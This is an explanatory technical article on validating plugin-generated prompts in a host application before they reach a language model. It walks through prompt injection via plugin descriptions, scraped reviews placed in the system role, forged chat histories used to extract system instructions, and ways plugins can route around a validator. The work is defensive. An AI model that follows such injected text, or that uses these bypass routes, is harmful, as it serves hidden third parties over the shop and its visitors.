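# Checking plugin-generated prompts in the host before they reach a language model

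## How plugins put text into a model's input, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. Most people use one through another application, such as an online shop's help chat, an email client, a code editor, or a general assistant like ChatGPT. Many of these applications also run plugins, or extensions, which are pieces of code or connected services that add functions the application's makers did not build. Plugins usually come from outside developers. The application that runs the plugins and connects to the model is called the host.

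A plugin-generated prompt is any text that a plugin causes to enter the model's input, whether the plugin wrote it or only passed it on. The host's makers did not write that text and often cannot predict it, yet their users will probably blame them for what the model does with it. One response is a central validator, a single component in the host that inspects every plugin-generated prompt and decides whether, and in what form, it goes on to the model. How much the validator can do depends first on how plugin text reaches the model and what tends to be wrong with it.

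For example, the owner of an online shop might install a plugin that summarises product reviews in the shop's help chat. When a visitor asks what other buyers thought of a kettle, the plugin collects forty reviews and the model turns them into a short paragraph.

### How a host assembles the input

The model itself retains nothing between replies, so the host has to supply the whole input each time. For the kettle question it would put together roughly this:

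- system instructions from the shop or the host's makers, which set out what the assistant is for and what it may discuss
- the conversation so far, ending with the visitor's question
- the plugin's own text, for instance a description of what the summariser does and an instruction to condense the reviews into a paragraph
- the retrieved data, here the forty reviews

With four thousand reviews instead of forty, the software usually searches them for passages that match the question and inserts only those. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

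Model providers let the caller attach a role to each piece of the input. The common roles are "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model's earlier replies, and "tool" for results from outside functions. Before the model runs, software joins all the pieces and their role labels into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model generates its reply from the whole sequence.

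Nothing in this process enforces a difference between instructions and text the model is only meant to summarise. With a database, a programmer can send a query and a customer's data separately, and the database will not run the data as a command. Language models offer no comparable guarantee, though some providers train their models to give system text the most authority and tool output the least, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) point out in *When AI Meets the Web* that an application can undermine this training by letting somebody change a single role token from "user" to "system". The same words then have the highest authority, in a situation the training never covered.

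Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. In direct injection, the user types the instructions. In indirect injection, the instructions are in data that the application fetches, such as a review, a web page or an email, and the user may not know about them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) attributes indirect injection to applications that combine developer instructions and outside data in one natural-language context and cannot reliably keep the two apart.

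### Three routes for plugin text

The simplest route is through the host's model interface, which gives plugins a function for sending requests to the model. The review summariser passes it an instruction and the reviews, and the host adds its credentials, sends the request on, and returns the answer. The plugin may have written nearly all of the input, but the host has the complete request before sending it, which makes this the most convenient case for a validator.

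Plugin text can also enter a conversation that the plugin shares with the user and with other plugins. In this case, the summariser registers with the assistant and contributes pieces of text instead of composing its own request. It supplies a description of its tool, the results the tool returns and perhaps some stored instructions. These pieces arrive at different times, so a validator that inspected only tool results would miss the others. For example, the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting outside services to assistants, allows a server to provide general instructions when it connects. According to OpenAI's developer change log, ChatGPT now reads these instructions and uses them alongside the tool descriptions.

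Text of this kind can affect replies unrelated to the plugin it came from. In June and July 2023, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner read the manifests and interface specifications of 268 ChatGPT plugins and tried out the ones that looked risky (*LLM Platform Security*, 2023). ChatGPT's plugin system, which no longer exists, loaded a plugin's description into the model's context as soon as the user enabled the plugin. One plugin, AMZPRO, helped sellers write product descriptions for Amazon, and its own description included an instruction to always reply in English. With AMZPRO enabled but unused, ChatGPT answered an Urdu question in English and kept using English for the rest of the session. OpenAI responded to the findings as a whole by saying that they posed no security risk to the platform.

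OpenAI closed that plugin system in the spring of 2024. According to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could no longer install plugins or start conversations with them from 19 March, but could continue existing conversations until 9 April. OpenAI replaced plugins with GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that kept the old plugin structure under the name Actions. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI's claim that GPTs had "full feature parity". Apps followed, and OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) opened submissions to outside developers on 17 December 2025. Alpic's *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP* describes a 2026 release that merged the app directory with the plugins of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* now defines a plugin as a bundle of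 skills, connected apps or both. The 2023 findings therefore concern a different product with the same name, although text from connected services still enters the model's context.

The remaining route is a direct call, in which the plugin contacts a model provider with its own key and the prompt never passes through the host's model connection. The WordPress plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined work this way. The site's owner pays for a provider key and enters it in the plugin's settings, and the plugin calls the provider from the website's server. The commercial plugins in the same study send the visitor's message to the plugin company, which then calls the model. One plugin called the provider from the visitor's browser, which exposed the key to anyone who looked. A validator inside the host can't check any of these prompts unless the host also controls the plugin's network access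 and keys.

### A malicious plugin, a careless one, and a sound one with bad data

Iqbal and colleagues note that the risks they found need not be deliberate. Bugs, poor security habits and vague interfaces can produce the same behaviour as an attacker. The cause still matters to someone building a check, because it changes what there is to detect.

Suppose the summariser's developer is malicious and earns a commission from a rival kettle brand. The plugin could instruct the model to dwell on this kettle's faults and mention the rival, or to work the visitor's past orders into the reply. A check could catch a request for order history, which a review summary doesn't need. The instruction to dwell on faults is much harder to catch because it reads like an ordinary editorial preference. The developer also chooses the wording and can revise it. In the old ChatGPT plugin system, developers ran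 plugins on their own servers, and Iqbal and colleagues listed changing a plugin's description after approval as one way to take over a session.

The usual definitions of prompt injection don't fit a hostile plugin well. Kaya and colleagues treat the application's developer as trusted and assume the attack comes from a user (direct injection) or from outside data (indirect injection). A hostile plugin is neither, because it looks like part of the application to the user but is an outsider to the host.

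A well-meaning but careless plugin author might paste all forty reviews into the system message, or send the visitor's whole customer record along with the product number. These mistakes are easier to check for because the validator can test the prompt's form without interpreting its meaning. Customer reviews do not belong in the system role, and no review summary requires a home address. To identify text from the review database, the validator needs a provenance label, a record that the host attaches to each piece of text to show which plugin or data source supplied it.

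In the last case, the plugin works correctly, keeping its own instruction separate and passing the reviews on as tool output. But one of the forty reviews includes a sentence telling any AI that reads the page to recommend another brand. A validator can check for commands where only opinions belong, as long as the reviews arrive as separate items. If the plugin had joined them to its own instruction, the validator would receive one long string in which commands are normal. Even with separate items, the check can make mistakes, because a reviewer might write "ignore the instructions in the manual, they're wrong" as helpful advice to other buyers. An injection check also isn't designed to catch a review that lies about the kettle but contains no instruction.

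This applies only if the text goes through the host's interface or the shared conversation. If the summariser calls the model directly, the check detects nothing in any of the three cases.

### What the study of chatbot plugins found

Kaya and colleagues looked for careless plugins on public websites and found many. They chose 17 plugins that connect a website's chat window to a commercial language model: seven for WordPress, the most widely used system for managing websites, and ten commercial products that work on any site. They then searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces of these plugins in page code, and found 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. They visited 200 of the sites in September 2024, and 125 had a chatbot that answered.

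They installed each plugin on a test site, connected it to an OpenAI model and watched the network traffic. Fourteen of the plugins use ordinary web requests, which carry no record of earlier ones, so something has to store the conversation. Eight of them, on about 8,000 sites, store it in the visitor's browser, which sends the history back with each new message. None of the eight verified that the returned history was genuine, so a visitor could rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies and, with seven of the eight, add messages under the system role. On 300 live sites with the most popular plugin, a plain request for the chatbot's system instructions succeeded 1% of the time, and the same request with a forged system message succeeded 56% of the time. A host that keeps its own copy of the conversation, or signs each message, can detect such a forgery without interpreting the text.

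Fifteen of the 17 plugins offer to scrape the owner's website for background material. In tests all fifteen collected text by third parties, such as customer reviews, together with the owner's own. Seven then placed the retrieved text in the system role, and only one used the tool role, where the instruction hierarchy expects it. (For most of the commercial plugins there was no log to consult, so the researchers got the chatbot to name the role and took a majority over five products. Those classifications are a bit less certain.)

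To measure exposure in real shops, the researchers randomly sampled 100 e-commerce sites that run the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them, and on 13 the chatbot could recount details from a customer's review. These 13 shops were exposed to attack, but the researchers planted no hostile text in them. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

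They measured the effect of the role in a simulated shop with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at ten runs per setting. A hostile comment on a product page tried to make the chatbot search the web for a competing brand and show the results. With a weak system prompt and no markers around the retrieved text, the comment succeeded in roughly 40% of runs when the software appended that text to the system prompt, and in 13% when the text went in as a tool result. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are presumably out of date. The gap between the two placements is more useful for a validator, which can read and correct the role field. Even with the correct role and stricter system prompts, about 5 to 10% of attempts still worked.

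The researchers reported the forged-history flaw to the eight makers in October 2024. The maker of the most popular plugin had moved message handling to its servers by December. Another now logs a warning but left the flaw in place, saying that some workflows rely on editing messages. The rest either did not reply or had not acted when the study appeared.

### How much injected text is on the public web

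The 13 exposed shops matter more if people are actually writing instructions for models into web pages. To count such instructions, Khodayari and colleagues compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, including variants, from earlier research and published incidents. They searched for these phrases in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million sites. They also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find internet-facing machines by scanning network addresses and so can reach servers that no web page links to. The searches produced 31,206 candidate matches.

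A match alone is weak evidence of prompt injection, because a tutorial on the subject contains the same phrases. The researchers extracted the text around each match, noted where it appeared in the server's response, and grouped similar matches. They accepted all matches in HTTP headers, the lines a server sends before a page, reasoning that such phrases hardly ever appear there by accident. For the rest, they read a random sample of 1,000 groups to identify recurring false alarms, and gave matches in the same surroundings the same label. They opened representative pages in a browser, reviewed deliberately hidden text first, and checked the remaining matches one by one. A text passed only if it functioned as an instruction to an automated reader, rather than describing or quoting one. Two reviewers divided the set between them, cross-checked a sample of 200 entries from each share, and confirmed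 15,387 entries in total.

| Source | Candidate matches | Confirmed injections | Pages with a confirmed injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 9,676 |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 1,868 |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 178 |
| Total | 31,206 | 15,387 | 11,722 |

Only the Common Crawl row can be used to estimate prevalence, since the researchers asked the other two services solely for pages that contained the phrases. The rate in that row is about eight pages in a million. This is a lower bound, because a search for known English phrases misses reworded text, other languages, instructions inside images and anything behind a login. In the same row, 57% of the matches were harmless, so blocking prompts on suspicious phrases alone risks rejecting many harmless ones.

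Site operators wrote 78% of the confirmed text, and contributors to platforms, such as people posting job adverts, wrote another 20%. Comments and similar user posts account for 1.4%. Much of the text is defensive, such as instructions to AI crawlers not to reuse personal information. About 70% is in places visitors wouldn't see, such as headers, metadata and comments in the page code, so a plugin that scrapes only visible text wouldn't collect it. The data includes a small number of cases like the kettle shop's, with 502 injections that try to force a positive review.

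Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work, on a task close to the shop plugin's. They asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. When the page was plain text, the models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs, and the smaller models did so in 8%. When the page kept its HTML markup, the rate fell to 1.1%, partly because the markup shows that text is hidden and partly because some models could not handle the longer input. In six runs, a model pointed out the injected instruction but still followed it. The scrapers in the chatbot-plugin study mostly produce plain text, the format with the higher rate.

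## Choosing where in the host the check sits

The review summariser's text passes through several pieces of software on its way to the model, and a developer could attach a validator to most of them. The main candidates are the programming framework the host's developers use, the client that connects the host to its plugins, the operating system, and a network gateway.

Along the way, the forty reviews can change from separate items with a known source into the middle of one long string. A check close to the plugin can therefore use more information about each piece of text, while a check at the edge of the network covers more plugins, including ones whose makers never planned for it. In some positions the check can change a prompt, and in others it can only stop it. If the check can change the prompt, the host could delete a home address, for example, and still answer the visitor.

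### In the programming framework

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source kit for building applications on language models. Its central object, the Kernel, holds the model connections and the plugins, which are groups of functions. Some of these are prompt functions, which are text templates that Semantic Kernel fills in and sends to a model. The rest are method functions, which are ordinary program code, such as a routine that fetches reviews from a database.

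A filter is a piece of the host's code that Semantic Kernel runs at a set point in this work, and the prompt render filter comes closest to a central validator. Suppose the summariser is a prompt function, and its template has an instruction to condense the reviews and a gap for the reviews themselves. Going by the description and sample code in Microsoft's *What are Filters?*, a call runs like this:

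1. Something in the host invokes the function. Semantic Kernel starts the filter and hands it a context object, which includes the function's name.
2. The filter calls the next step in the chain. Semantic Kernel puts the forty reviews into the gap, which produces the rendered prompt.
3. Control returns to the filter, which can now read the finished text and replace any part of it. Removing personal information is one of the uses Microsoft suggests.
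4. Semantic Kernel sends the text to the model. If the filter has supplied a result of its own, the model never receives the prompt.

Microsoft offers the option of supplying a result mainly for returning a stored answer, which saves a model call. A validator can also use it to return a refusal.

The filter can identify the plugin by name from the function's details, but it can't distinguish the plugin's instruction from the reviews because the rendered prompt is a single string. To test the reviews separately, the host has to check them before the template is filled in, while they are still arguments to the function. Semantic Kernel has another filter for this, the function invocation filter, which runs around every function and has access to its arguments and result.

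The host also needs the function invocation filter, because the prompt render filter does not run for method functions. If the summariser is a method that fetches reviews and returns them to the conversation, there is no template to render, but the function invocation filter still runs and can replace the method's result before the model gets it. When the model chooses which functions to call, an auto function invocation filter also runs. It has access to the chat history, the list of functions due to run and the number of rounds so far, and it can end the process early.

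Some text still gets past all of these. A method can contact a model provider over its own connection, and the filters around it can check only the method's input and output. Host code can also send a conversation directly to Semantic Kernel's chat service without calling a function. According to Microsoft, filters then run only if the caller also passes the Kernel object. Even then, the prompt render filter presumably doesn't run, since a ready-made conversation has no template. Microsoft also doesn't list a filter for the descriptions that tell a model what each function does, so the host would have to check those when it loads the plugin.

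Semantic Kernel nests filters, so when two apply at the same point, the one registered first starts first and finishes last. A validator that tests the finished prompt should therefore be registered first. Otherwise another filter could edit the text after the validator has approved it. Microsoft does not guarantee any order for filters registered through dependency injection, a common technique in which the framework creates and connects components. Adding filters directly to the Kernel fixes their order, but it also lets running code remove or rearrange them later, so a host shouldn't pass the Kernel object to an untrusted plugin.

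Because the filters belong to the Kernel, a host loses them when it moves to Microsoft Agent Framework, Microsoft's development kit for AI agents and their workflows. The host's developers must reattach the check at whatever points that framework provides. They should then retest the cases that cause trouble in Semantic Kernel, namely a method that returns outside text, a direct call to the chat service, and an edit made after approval.

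### In the protocol client

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a plugin is a server, and the host contains a client that connects to it. The server may run on the same computer or on somebody else's. Everything it contributes to a conversation, including its tool descriptions and results, arrives through the client. A validator in the client receives each contribution as a separate message from a known server, and can rewrite it because the client is part of the host.

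MCP also has a feature called sampling, which lets a server request a generated reply (a completion) from the host's model without an API key of its own. Sampling is MCP's version of the model interface that some hosts give their plugins, and it lets the validator check the plugin's entire prompt.

Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* specification page sets out the exchange as it works in the protocol version of 28 July 2026. If the shop's summariser were an MCP server, one request would go as follows:

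1. A visitor asks about the kettle, and the client calls the summariser's tool.
2. The server replies that it needs more input before it can finish. Its reply contains a sampling request, with a list of messages, a maximum length for the answer, and optional fields such as a system prompt and a preferred model.
3. The client shows the request to a person, who can approve, edit or decline it.
4. The client sends the approved version to a model of its own choosing.
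5. The client shows the model's answer to the person, who can again approve or change it.
6. The client repeats the original tool call with the answer attached. The server finishes its work and returns the summary as an ordinary tool result.

If the person declines, the client can stop, because the server isn't waiting for a reply. In earlier versions, the server sent its request over a connection that both sides kept open.

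Since the first version of the feature, the Model Context Protocol specification has recommended, but not required, that a person always be able to deny a request. It leaves the design of that approval step to the host. In a coding tool, the person might be a programmer who understands the prompt. In the shop's help chat, it would be someone asking about a kettle who doesn't intend to check forty reviews first. A host like that would probably use an automatic validator instead of a person. The specification also recommends that both sides validate message content.

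Besides editing the messages, the client may change or ignore the system prompt without telling the server. It may do the same with a field that asks for extra context, either from this server or from every server connected to the host. The specification gives the example of a client that limits this context to avoid sharing sensitive information. The client may also override the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, the sequences that end a reply, and any settings specific to one provider. Hints about which model to use are advisory. The exception is the maximum length, which the client must respect.

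This freedom is useful for a validator. Seven of the chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied put retrieved text in the system role. If a server did that in a sampling request, the client could drop the system prompt or move its contents, and the exchange would still complete.

Keeping instructions apart from data is harder. The protocol requires a message with tool results to contain nothing else, which separates retrieved data when a server sends it as a tool result. But a server can also put an instruction and its data in the same string in a user message, as the summarising example in Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* guide for TypeScript developers does. A validator would then have the same difficulty separating them as it has with a rendered prompt in Semantic Kernel, although it would at least have the server's name.

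A server may also let the model use tools during sampling. When the model calls a tool, the server runs it and sends a new request with the earlier messages and the tool's results. This can repeat many times, and every request passes through the client. The server supplies the history each time, including what the model supposedly said before. Kaya and colleagues found chatbots that accepted a forged history from the visitor's browser, and a client that accepts the server's version of the model's earlier replies without checking it has much the same weakness. The specification advises against keeping the list of messages between requests, so to detect changes, a host might instead store a short cryptographic fingerprint of each reply.

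According to Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* guide for Ruby developers, each sampling request must belong to a call the client started. A host can therefore trace a prompt back to a particular tool call, which helps when investigating a bad answer.

### What the end of sampling takes away

The July 2026 version deprecated sampling, though the feature will keep working until at least late July 2027. In the release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) tells developers not to adopt it in new software. The specification directs existing users to model providers' interfaces instead.

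The reasons come from Van Gent (2026), *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, an April proposal. He argues that sampling is hard to implement correctly because a client needs an approval step, a way of selecting models, security measures and support for repeated tool use. He writes that few clients support sampling, even though it has been in the specification since November 2024, and he partly blames this complexity. He cites the protocol's table of client features but gives no figures. Servers can also bypass sampling by calling a provider directly, which gives them full control over the model and its settings.

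Van Gent's remaining argument is that removing sampling is a net positive for security. Sampling lets servers obtain completions through the client, which creates openings for prompt injection and data theft, and removing it closes them. He adds that deprecation introduces no new security concerns.

He is right about the benefit for the host's own model. Without sampling, a server can't ask for context from the host's other servers, propose a system prompt to the host's model, or run up the host's bill. If the summariser calls a provider with its own key, the model it reaches gets only the parts of the shop's conversation that the host put in the tool call. The answer comes back as a tool result, which the host can check.

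But the host can no longer check the prompt. The summariser might send a customer's whole record to a provider the shop has never dealt with, or text in one of the forty reviews might hijack the summariser's own model call and make it recommend another brand. The host would receive only the finished paragraph, where "several buyers preferred a rival kettle" looks like an honest summary. An injection check might well have caught the sentence in the review that caused this, but that sentence would never reach the host's validator. The claim of no new security concerns holds for attacks on the client, but it is too strong for a host that is responsible for how its plugins treat customer data, because that host can no longer check what they send to a model.

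How much a host loses without sampling depends on whether it ever supported it, and by Van Gent's account most didn't. Sampling also never covered everything, since a server on someone else's machine could always call a provider directly. But it gave honest developers a reason to go through the host, because they needed no key and paid no bill. The TypeScript guide now tells them to import a provider's library and use their own key, and notes that only one line of the tool's code has to change. The maintainers' case for a smaller protocol seems reasonable to someone who has to implement it. For someone building a central validator, though, the change means that careful plugins, like careless ones, will send prompts the host can't see.

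The official documentation is inconsistent about the replacement. The TypeScript and Ruby guides recommend calling a provider, but Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* page for Python developers tells servers to put the sampling request inside their reply to a tool call, as in the kettle example. On the client, the same handler receives both this form of request and the older one, so a validator attached to it can keep checking requests from old and new connections during the transition. A new host shouldn't depend on this arrangement, though, because the specification deprecates sampling as a whole.

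The client remains a good place to check tool descriptions and tool results, which the deprecation doesn't affect. The new version also lets clients cache a server's list of tools for a stated time. A validator should check the list each time the client fetches it, before the client caches it.

### In the operating system

A check in the operating system could cover every host on a computer without any work by the hosts' developers. Microsoft announced a similar approach for Windows 11 on 19 May 2025. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a trusted Windows proxy that carries all traffic between MCP clients and servers. The proxy applies policies and consent in one place and records what agents (applications in which a model chooses and carries out actions) do on the user's behalf. Users approve each combination of client and tool, and Windows lists only servers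 that meet a set of security requirements.

One of those requirements is that a server's tool definitions must not change while it is running. A host can therefore check a tool's description once and rely on the result until the server stops, without the later changes that Iqbal and colleagues warned of.

Microsoft warned in the same announcement that the requirements might change and that the first private preview might include protections that were not yet enforced. The public preview followed on 18 November 2025. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) explains that the proxy verifies who is calling, enforces permissions and logs every interaction, for both local and remote servers. The coverage had narrowed, or at least Microsoft described it more narrowly. In May the proxy was to carry all MCP traffic, and in November it carried traffic to the servers in Windows' own registry. Connections to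 unregistered servers would seem to fall outside it. The November requirements cover trusted signing, declared capabilities and containment, but do not mention fixed tool definitions.

All the features are off by default, and the user has to turn on a setting labelled experimental to use them. Winaero reported that MCP support arrived in Windows 11 build 26220.7344, in the Dev and Beta channels, which let people try unfinished versions. Microsoft also attaches a prerelease notice to its documentation for the registry.

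Microsoft's more recent announcements have focused on containment. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) on 2 June and did not mention the MCP proxy. MXC lets developers define which files and network addresses an agent may reach, and Windows enforces those limits while the agent runs. An agent can run in a restricted process, or in a separate session with its own account, which blocks its access to the user's desktop and clipboard. JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026) reported that MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October, with support for tools including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. According to HotHardware's *Windows, Surface And RTX Spark Event*, it also works on Linux and macOS.

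MXC limits what happens after a model has followed a bad instruction, but it doesn't inspect prompts. Its network rules could help a host stop plugins from calling model providers directly.

The proxy is well placed to identify the sender because each registered server has its own identity. But Microsoft lists only authentication, permission and logging as its functions. Microsoft has not described it as rewriting messages or testing them for injected instructions, although it said in May that other security products could observe the traffic there and respond. The proxy also carries only MCP messages. When the shop's assistant joins the reviews to its system instructions and sends the result to a provider, that request is ordinary web traffic and doesn't pass through the proxy. The proxy is useful to a host developer on machines that have it, but the developer can't set its rules or assume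 that a customer has turned it on.

### In a gateway on the network

A gateway is a separate program that traffic between applications and services must pass through. A gateway that checks plugin text can sit either between the host and the model provider or between the host and its plugins.

A gateway in front of the provider receives the complete request, including every role and message. It works with any application framework or programming language, so a company can cover all its applications with one installation. If the company also forces all outgoing model calls through the gateway, the gateway catches plugins that call a provider from the company's own servers, as the WordPress plugins in the chatbot study do. The gateway can change or reject requests.

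The gateway receives the reviews after the host has merged them with everything else, so it can't tell which plugin wrote which sentence unless the host attaches provenance labels. If all the plugins use the host's key, the gateway can only identify the host. It usually can't ask the visitor anything either. It also can't check prompts from plugins that send the visitor's message to their maker's own servers, because those servers call the model from a different network.

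A gateway on the plugin side would seem to solve the problem of identity, since it can stand in front of one particular server. Microsoft's *MCP Governance Policies* describes a proxy of this kind. An administrator starts it with a policy and the name of an MCP server, and from then on it stands between the agent and that server. For every tool call, it does the following:

1. It cleans the call's inputs of dangerous patterns.
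2. It applies a limit on the number of calls, if the administrator has set one.
3. It compares the tool's name and its arguments with a list of rules, and the first rule that matches decides.
4. It records the decision, and then forwards the call or denies it.

The rules can forbid a tool outright, limit file access to certain folders, or reject arguments that match a pattern, such as a database command that deletes records. Microsoft supplies four ready-made policies. The weakest, for demonstrations, allows everything, and the "strict" one allows only the tools on its list.

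The proxy intercepts only tool calls and passes all other MCP traffic through unchanged, so it misses most plugin-generated text. A tool call carries text from the model to the plugin, but a validator for plugin-generated prompts has to test text going the other way. When the shop's assistant asks the summariser for reviews of the kettle, the proxy tests the product number. The tool's description has already passed through, so the proxy would not have stopped an instruction like AMZPRO's to always reply in English. The forty reviews come back in the server's reply, and none of the steps Microsoft lists applies to replies. In the July 2026 version of MCP, a sampling request also travels inside a reply to a tool call, so it would probably get through too.

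The proxy is still useful. If a review persuades the model to run a system command or read a file of passwords, a proxy rule can deny the call. A host with powerful tools needs this protection against the consequences of an injection, but the proxy does not check what plugins tell the model.

Microsoft's related package, mcp-trust-proxy, also takes the caller into account. In its sample configuration, an agent needs a trust score of at least 800 to write a file, but an agent with a score of 600 may still read one. The score applies to the calling agent and doesn't reflect where the text in its context came from, so an agent with a high score can still be acting on a hostile review.

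The July 2026 version of MCP makes simple gateways easier to build. Each web request now has to carry the method and the tool's name in its headers, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call without reading the message. But the headers don't contain the plugin's text, so a gateway that tests content still has to read the whole message and the server's replies.

### Comparing the positions

The governance proxy and a gateway in front of the provider have so little in common that they need separate rows.

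| Position | Text the check receives | Can it identify the plugin? | Can it rewrite? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (Semantic Kernel filters) | Rendered prompts, plus the arguments and results of functions | Yes, though the passages inside a rendered prompt have no separate source | Yes | Calls that a method makes over its own connection, and conversations sent to the chat service without the Kernel |
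| MCP client | Tool descriptions, tool results and, until its removal, sampling requests | Yes, by server | Yes | Prompts that servers send to providers with their own keys, and plugins that don't use MCP |
| Windows MCP proxy (preview) | MCP traffic to and from registered servers | Yes, by server | Microsoft describes permissions and logging only | Servers outside the registry, and the host's requests to the model |
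| Gateway in front of the provider | The complete model request | Only with provenance labels or a separate key for each plugin | Yes | Calls made from other companies' networks |
| Microsoft's governance proxy | The arguments of tool calls | Yes, by server and tool | It cleans arguments and denies calls | Tool descriptions, tool results and all other MCP messages |

A workable rule is to put the main check in the host's code, at the last point where each piece of plugin text is still separate and the host can identify its source. After that point, the host should only join the pieces, and no plugin or filter should be able to add to them. For an MCP plugin, this point is normally the client. In Semantic Kernel, it is the function invocation filter, and the prompt render filter then provides a final check of the assembled text.

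To apply the rule, the developer has to list every route by which a plugin can reach a model and find that point on each one. The kettle shop would test the summariser's description when the owner installs the plugin, test each review as it comes back, and confirm just before sending that no review has ended up in the system role. If a plugin calls a provider from the shop's own server, the host's code has no such point, and a gateway in front of the provider is the next best choice. If the call comes from the plugin maker's servers, the shop can't check it from any position and has to decide whether to trust that company with the whole conversation.

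## Keeping plugins from going round the check

A check in the right place can still fail if a plugin can send its prompt by another path or change the check itself. Operating system designers faced the same problem decades ago, and their terms still describe it most clearly.

James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force in 1972, is about computers shared by many users, some of whom might be hostile. It describes a reference monitor, which approves or refuses every attempt by a program to use data or another program. The mechanism that does this must meet three conditions: the system always invokes it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

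In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the name "complete mediation" to the principle that a system checks every access to every object. They pointed out that this requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. They also advised being suspicious of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since.

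Another of their principles is that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to allow it. If a system requires explicit permission, a mistake usually causes a refusal that somebody soon complains about, whereas a mistake in a system that allows everything except what is on a list usually lets something through, possibly without anybody noticing.

Software developers still use this model. For example, the documentation of CPEX, a framework for enforcing policies in AI applications, uses it to explain CPEX's role.

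Anderson's monitor applied exact rules, such as whether a certain user may read a certain file, but a central validator may also have to interpret text, perhaps with a machine-learning model that nobody can verify completely. One way to deal with this is to separate the tests from the gate, a small piece of code that holds the model credentials and sends nothing until it has a decision. The tests can then be large, fallible and easy to replace. Only the gate can meet Anderson's conditions, but it is the part that plugins would have to get round.

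For a host with plugins, the principles lead to five requirements:

- Only the host holds the credentials for the model, since a plugin that has them can call the provider itself.
- The host restricts outgoing connections, because a plugin can bring its own key or send text to its maker's server.
- Plugins run in separate processes from the validator. Code in the same process shares memory, so one piece can usually read or change what another is using.
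- Plugins can't change the validator's code, its settings or its place in the order of checks.
- The validator fails closed, which means that it refuses a prompt when the check errors or times out. A validator that lets the prompt pass in that case fails open.

### How WordPress 7.0 handles a prompt

WordPress is a useful case because its plugins used to connect to model providers on their own, like those Kaya and colleagues examined. Version 7.0, released on 20 May 2026 according to WordPress' *What's new for developers? (June 2026)* (2026), gives them a shared way to connect. The developer note *Introducing the AI Client in WordPress 7.0* (WordPress, 2026) describes how the site's administrators configure the providers and a plugin lists its preferred models. WordPress itself includes no provider. Provider plugins supply the connections, and the project maintains three of these plugins.

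If the kettle shop's review summariser used the AI Client, a request would go like this:

1. The summariser calls the function `wp_ai_client_prompt()` with its instruction and the reviews. WordPress returns a prompt builder, an object to which the plugin can add more text, a system instruction, earlier messages and settings.
2. The summariser asks the builder whether text generation is available, so that it can hide its button if not.
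3. Later, it asks the builder to generate the summary.
4. Before answering either question, WordPress checks whether AI is switched off for the site. If it is on, WordPress runs a filter named `wp_ai_client_prevent_prompt`. Any plugin can attach a function, or callback, to this filter, and a central validator would do so too. Each callback receives the current decision, which starts as "do not prevent", and a copy of the builder.
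5. If the final decision is to prevent the prompt, WordPress stops there. Otherwise it goes ahead with the plugin's request.

If the check refuses a prompt, WordPress does not call the provider. A plugin that asked about availability gets the answer "no", as it would on a site without a provider, and a plugin that asked for text gets an error. WordPress' *class WP_AI_Client_Prompt_Builder {}* gives this error the code `prompt_prevented` and the HTTP status 503, which normally means that a service is unavailable. The builder keeps the error, so a second attempt with the same builder also fails.

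Axtolab's *Hard stop internals* documents a commercial plugin that uses the filter to enforce spending limits. Axtolab reports that in its tests with live providers, blocked calls never appeared in the providers' logs. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it agrees with the source code, which refuses a call before sending any request to a provider.

### What the filter lets a validator read and change

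The filter was built for switching AI on and off, and the example in the developer note blocks every prompt from users who aren't administrators. A callback can only allow or block a whole prompt. If one of the forty reviews contains an instruction to recommend another brand, the validator can't drop just that review. The visitor gets no summary, and the error doesn't include a reason the plugin could act on.

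Even reading the prompt is awkward. The builder's documented methods in WordPress add content, change settings, test for support or start generation, but none returns the prompt text. The builder stores that text in a private property, so a validator would have to read it with PHP's reflection functions, and any new release could break that.

A callback also receives no indication of whether the plugin is checking availability or requesting text. The support check in the developer note uses "test" as its prompt. If a validator rejected that placeholder, for instance because it lacked an expected field, the plugin would hide its feature before a visitor had asked anything.

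Judging by the WordPress 7.0 source, a callback may be able to change the real prompt through its copy of the builder, although WordPress describes the copy as read-only and Axtolab writes that callbacks cannot change the real prompt. When PHP copies an object, the copy shares any objects inside the original, unless the class defines its own way of copying. The WordPress class doesn't, and it keeps the prompt in an inner object, so the copy and the original appear to share the prompt. A validator shouldn't use this to rewrite text, since WordPress doesn't support it and may prevent it at any time. More seriously, another plugin's callback might change a prompt after the validator has approved it, which is the problem that registration order solves in Semantic Kernel.

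### Prompts that never reach the filter

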